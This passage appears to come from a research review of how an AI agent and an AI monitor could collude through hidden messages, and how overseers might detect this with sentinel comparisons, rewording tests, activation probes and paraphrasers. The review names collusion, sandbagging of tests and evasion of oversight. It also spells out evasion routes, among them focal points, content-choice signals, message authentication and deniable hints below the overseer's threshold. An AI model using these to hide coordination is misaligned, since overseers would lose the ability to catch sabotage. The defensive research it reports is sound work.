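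They next trained models to track the coin in code words. One model used a single code word for each side of the coin, another used two for each side, and a third learned no code. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the receiver knew the larger code and the sentinel knew none. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel knew half the code, and to about zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model.

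In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning about a program with a secret trigger, and asked each reader to recover the trigger. More training produced a larger gap. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because a model from the same family could partly read the cipher. Anwar and colleagues mention stricter safeguards in the newer models as another possible cause.

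In the coin task, the gap shrank when the researchers made the sentinel reason for longer, and the sentinel worked out the meanings of the code words more often. The same signal can therefore be less secret when the overseer has more computing power.

Not every trained code had a positive gap. One model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without naming their nationality. The tone affected the eventual decision, but the receiver and the untrained sentinel both predicted that decision with 88 per cent accuracy, and the sentinel gained more from the summary than the receiver did.

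That result matters for focal points, which are signs that stand out to every copy of a model. If the agent and the monitor use one and the sentinel is another copy of their model, the sentinel will read it too and the gap will be close to zero. Anwar and colleagues suggest using human reviewers as the sentinel when the aim is to find what humans cannot see. The engineers could also ask the sentinel to explain its answer.

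### What the comparison requires

The test works only if the engineers can replay the note to both readers, observe their answers safely and see the effect during the test. If the monitor would act on the hidden information only months later, the test could miss it. The engineers must also choose a relevant question. In one experiment, a cipher that left digits unchanged produced almost no gap between readers when they solved maths problems, but a large one when they looked for remarks showing that the writer knew it was being evaluated.

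The software company's main obstacle is that scoring the readers requires knowing which flaws the agent introduced deliberately, and the engineers will have very few confirmed cases.

A colluding monitor might deliberately do badly on the test. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because a monitor that ignored the note completely would look odd, and one that matched the sentinel would need to know how capable the sentinel was. The overseer can keep that capability secret or use several sentinels. Nobody has tested this defence on a monitor with a real motive to conceal a code. In all these experiments, the researchers simulated a single model writing to itself.

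When the comparison works, steganographic skill is less of a bottleneck, because even a better-disguised note leaves a gap if it helps the monitor more than it helps the sentinel.

### Testing whether the partner reacts to wording

The steganographic gap shows that a reader can use a message when asked, which is weaker evidence than showing that it does so in its normal work. Denamganaï's partner–outsider test measures behaviour during normal work and needs no answer key. It rewords a message without changing its meaning and records how much the intended partner's behaviour changes. It then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes.

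The test measures change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

If the monitor would pass a patch 90 per cent of the time with the original note and 30 per cent with the reworded one, the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider passes it 30 per cent of the time in both cases, its distance is zero and the partner–outsider gap is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the change that appears when he asks the same question again, because models' answers vary between runs.

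He tried the test in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, one seller used a feature of its messages' wording, unrelated to their meaning, to tell another seller whether to keep or lower its price. He replayed 40 trading hours from the ten markets in each condition.

| Condition | Partner–outsider gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
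| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Hidden code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Hidden code and a matching open statement | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Hidden code and a contradictory open statement | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

A detector that read only the first seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because ordinary sellers talked openly about minimum prices. The behavioural test distinguished markets with a code from those without one, but it couldn't detect sellers who colluded only because they shared a reward.

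The test's success comes from a narrow setup. Denamganaï told the partner what the code meant and wrote the other seller's messages himself, so no model had to invent or conceal a signal. He also chose a code that rewording would destroy. The test changes only the latest message, and he assumes that the colluders don't know about the test. Colluders who expected it might authenticate their messages and ignore reworded ones. The test would also miss a code carried by the choice of what to say, because rewording would leave that code intact.

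The software company's choice of outsider creates another blind spot. If the company already starts a fresh monitor for every patch, with no private memory, the monitor and the outsider are identical. Both will react to a sign that stands out to their model or that training stored in their weights, so the gap between them will be zero. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider from another developer in future work. The engineers could also check whether the monitor's own verdict flips when the meaning stays the same, which would need explaining even if every copy does it.

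Where the test applies, it makes steganographic skill less of a bottleneck, as the steganographic gap does. Even if the agent's message is perfectly secure, the test could still reveal that the monitor depends on the message's wording.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes, instead of its messages. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations. If a probe could recognise the decision to collude, hiding the message would not help. Earlier tests reported almost perfect detection, but they compared agents that had been told to collude with honest agents that had not.

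In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the instruction but refused it. They ran 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with the model Qwen3-14B. In the reviews, colluders tried to win approval for a flawed change, much as the software company's agent would.

The table gives their results for the committees. AUC here is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen refuser.

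| Probe | AUC with the instruction present | AUC with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Trained with refusers as honest examples | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents' free choices | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The published method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a second published detector, which flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. Both methods mainly detected that somebody had told the agent to collude.

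The probe trained with refusers, which had seemed to solve the problem, lost most of its advantage when the researchers removed some of the text and had it score the same public messages again. They removed the instruction, the private messages and an extra sentence in the refusers' prompts saying that they had decided not to take part. The AUC also fell from 1.00 to 0.75 in the code reviews, and to 0.77 and 0.80 for two other models. Removing the text gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the drop.

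The researchers tested whether the activations contain the decision by giving agents the same instruction and letting each choose. A probe trained on those choices kept more of its accuracy when they removed the instruction, so the activations did contain some trace of the decision. But when the researchers allowed false alarms in only 1 per cent of honest discussions, the best version of this probe caught 45 per cent of attempts, compared with 86 per cent for the probe that mostly detected the instruction.

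Probes could still help when a goal comes from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to pursue the colluders' choice with no instruction to do so in their prompts. The instruction-based probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUC of 0.995. But at the threshold set in the earlier tests, it raised false alarms in 21 per cent of discussions with honestly trained agents. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected a trace of the training texts rather than the goal itself.

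In 57 per cent of collusion attempts in the same study's committees, no colluder argued publicly for the favoured option before the vote. A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Some of the gap between probes and text detectors therefore comes from evidence missing from the discussion, and a better text detector could not close that part.

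A probe that reliably detected the decision to collude would make steganographic skill much less of a bottleneck, but current probes change the answer only a little. If an agent and a monitor learned to cooperate through rewards, there would be no instruction for a probe to find. The software company could not use probes if the service it bought its models through kept their activations private.

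### Rewriting the notes

The overseer can also interfere with the signal without finding it, like the active warden in the prisoners' problem. Another model can paraphrase each note before the monitor sees it. If the agent chose between two equally good words to send a bit, the paraphraser may choose the other one.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) ran the first careful test of this defence in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*. They could not rely on the models of the time to hide much, so they built programs that hid messages in answers, in some cases by controlling the choice of words directly. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answers, and the programs tried to recover the messages. Several programs conveyed many bits before paraphrasing, but afterwards nearly all conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

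The result held only if the paraphraser was too weak to recognise and preserve the hidden message, yet good enough to keep the answer useful. Paraphrasing worked best when the paraphraser saw the original question and kept only what was relevant, and when a separate check penalised suspicious text. On open-ended questions, paraphrasing measurably lowered answer quality.

Some long messages may still get through when the average is 2 bits. If a 30-bit message arrives intact one time in 15 and is otherwise lost, the capacity formula Roger and Greenblatt used gives about 1.6 bits. Such a channel is useless for sustained reasoning but might be enough for an agent that needs to succeed only once.

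The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte could also still allow collusion. A 400-token note is about 1.6 kilobytes long, so it could carry nearly 5 bits, and the monitor needs only 4.4 bits to pick the deliberate flaw out of 21 flawed patches.

Later work found that very short messages can survive paraphrasing. Denamganaï reports that Mathew and colleagues showed that one-bit signals developed against a paraphraser still got through more than 90 per cent of the time on a set of maths questions. But paraphrasing destroyed nearly everything in the long messages of MEC-LLM, the trained high-capacity system. The code that Dineen and colleagues' models learned should be vulnerable too, since the models' four summaries differed only in wording.

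### Why meaning survives

A paraphraser can change a message's wording but must keep its meaning. The wartime censor who replaced "dead" with "deceased" could disrupt a code based on the choice between those words. But if the news of a death was the signal, any faithful paraphrase would still convey it.

Denamganaï expresses this as a chain. Let *Y* be the secret, *Z* the original text, *M* its meaning and *Z*′ the paraphrase. An ideal paraphraser works only from the meaning, so

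*Y* → *Z* → *M* → *Z*′

Information can disappear at each step but cannot return, which gives

I(*Y*; *Z*′) ≤ I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ H(*M*)

for a given context. The paraphrase can convey no more about the secret than the meaning did, and the meaning can convey no more than its own entropy. A perfect paraphraser removes everything that depended only on wording. If the agent had two equally likely and equally reasonable things to say, the choice between them could still carry one bit. Motwani and colleagues proved that paraphrasing cannot remove information of this kind.

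Real paraphrasers can also fail to remove a hidden message when they lack the knowledge to choose a safe alternative. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two function calls in a program whose order may or may not matter. A weak model might flag the order as a possible message but be unable to determine whether the calls can be safely swapped. The software company can paraphrase the agent's notes freely, but the patch must still work, and changing it could introduce new flaws or remove evidence of old ones. Strict coding standards would leave the agent fewer choices that could carry a message. The company could also withhold the notes and show the monitor only the patch, but this would remove an explanation that might help an honest monitor.

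Rewriting can expose a signal as well as destroy it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser to shrink the steganographic gap while preserving the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by putting the hidden information into words that the sentinel could use and an engineer could read. But the training required a known task and access to a receiver that understood the code, and they demonstrated it only on coin flips.

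Comparing performance before and after a paraphrase is a less dependable way to test for a code. Anwar and colleagues note that performance may fall because the paraphraser dropped an honest step, or stay the same because the code survived.

Paraphrasing makes steganographic skill more of a bottleneck for signals that depend on wording, because the agent must find a signal that survives the rewrite. It does much less against signals sent through the choice of content. These require little control over wording, but the monitor must still know what the choice means, and the choice must look natural for the patch.

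### A hint strong enough to act on

So far, the agent has needed a signal that the engineers do not notice. Steven Pinker and colleagues' 2008 theory of indirect speech suggests that a noticeable signal may also work if it is deniable. A driver who tells a police officer that perhaps they could settle the matter here has not clearly offered a bribe. A corrupt officer may take the hint, while an honest one may lack the evidence to make an arrest.

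*Who Else Is In?* expresses this with two thresholds. The partner cooperates when the strength of the evidence, *E*, reaches θ_C, and the observer punishes when it reaches θ_D. If θ_C is lower than θ_D, any hint for which

θ_C ≤ *E* < θ_D

persuades the partner without giving the observer enough to act on. In experiments with language models, *Who Else Is In?* found that vaguer messages can reduce detection faster than they reduce coordination.

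The overseer and the monitor have different thresholds because their mistakes do different amounts of harm. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An overseer who followed his ratio would accuse an agent only if the odds of guilt were at least ten to one. If one patch in 1,000 has a deliberate flaw, the overseer needs about 13.3 bits of evidence, while a monitor willing to act at even odds needs about 10. Suppose the agent always uses a certain mark to signal a flaw, and the mark appears by accident in one ordinary note out of 2,000. Seeing the mark provides 11 bits. Both parties would then put the chance of a deliberate flaw at about 67 per cent, which is enough for the monitor but not for the overseer.

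Steganographic skill is therefore less of a bottleneck when the overseer must prove its case before acting. The agent only has to keep an innocent explanation available, even if the signal isn't completely hidden.

The software company's engineers can read the patch, which is less drastic than making an accusation. If reading a patch takes an hour and a deliberate flaw would take 100 hours to repair, a careful reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a flaw is above 1 per cent. A hint that gives the monitor 67 per cent confidence would therefore justify a reading, and so would the common mark, which raises the chance only to 9 per cent.

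Easy inspection closes the gap only if the engineers recognise the hint. The definition in *Who Else Is In?* covers both an observer that understands the message but cannot prove it and one that misses the message altogether. Easy inspection addresses only the first case. If engineers inspect on weak suspicion, deniability is no longer enough, and the agent again needs a signal that the monitor notices and the engineers miss.
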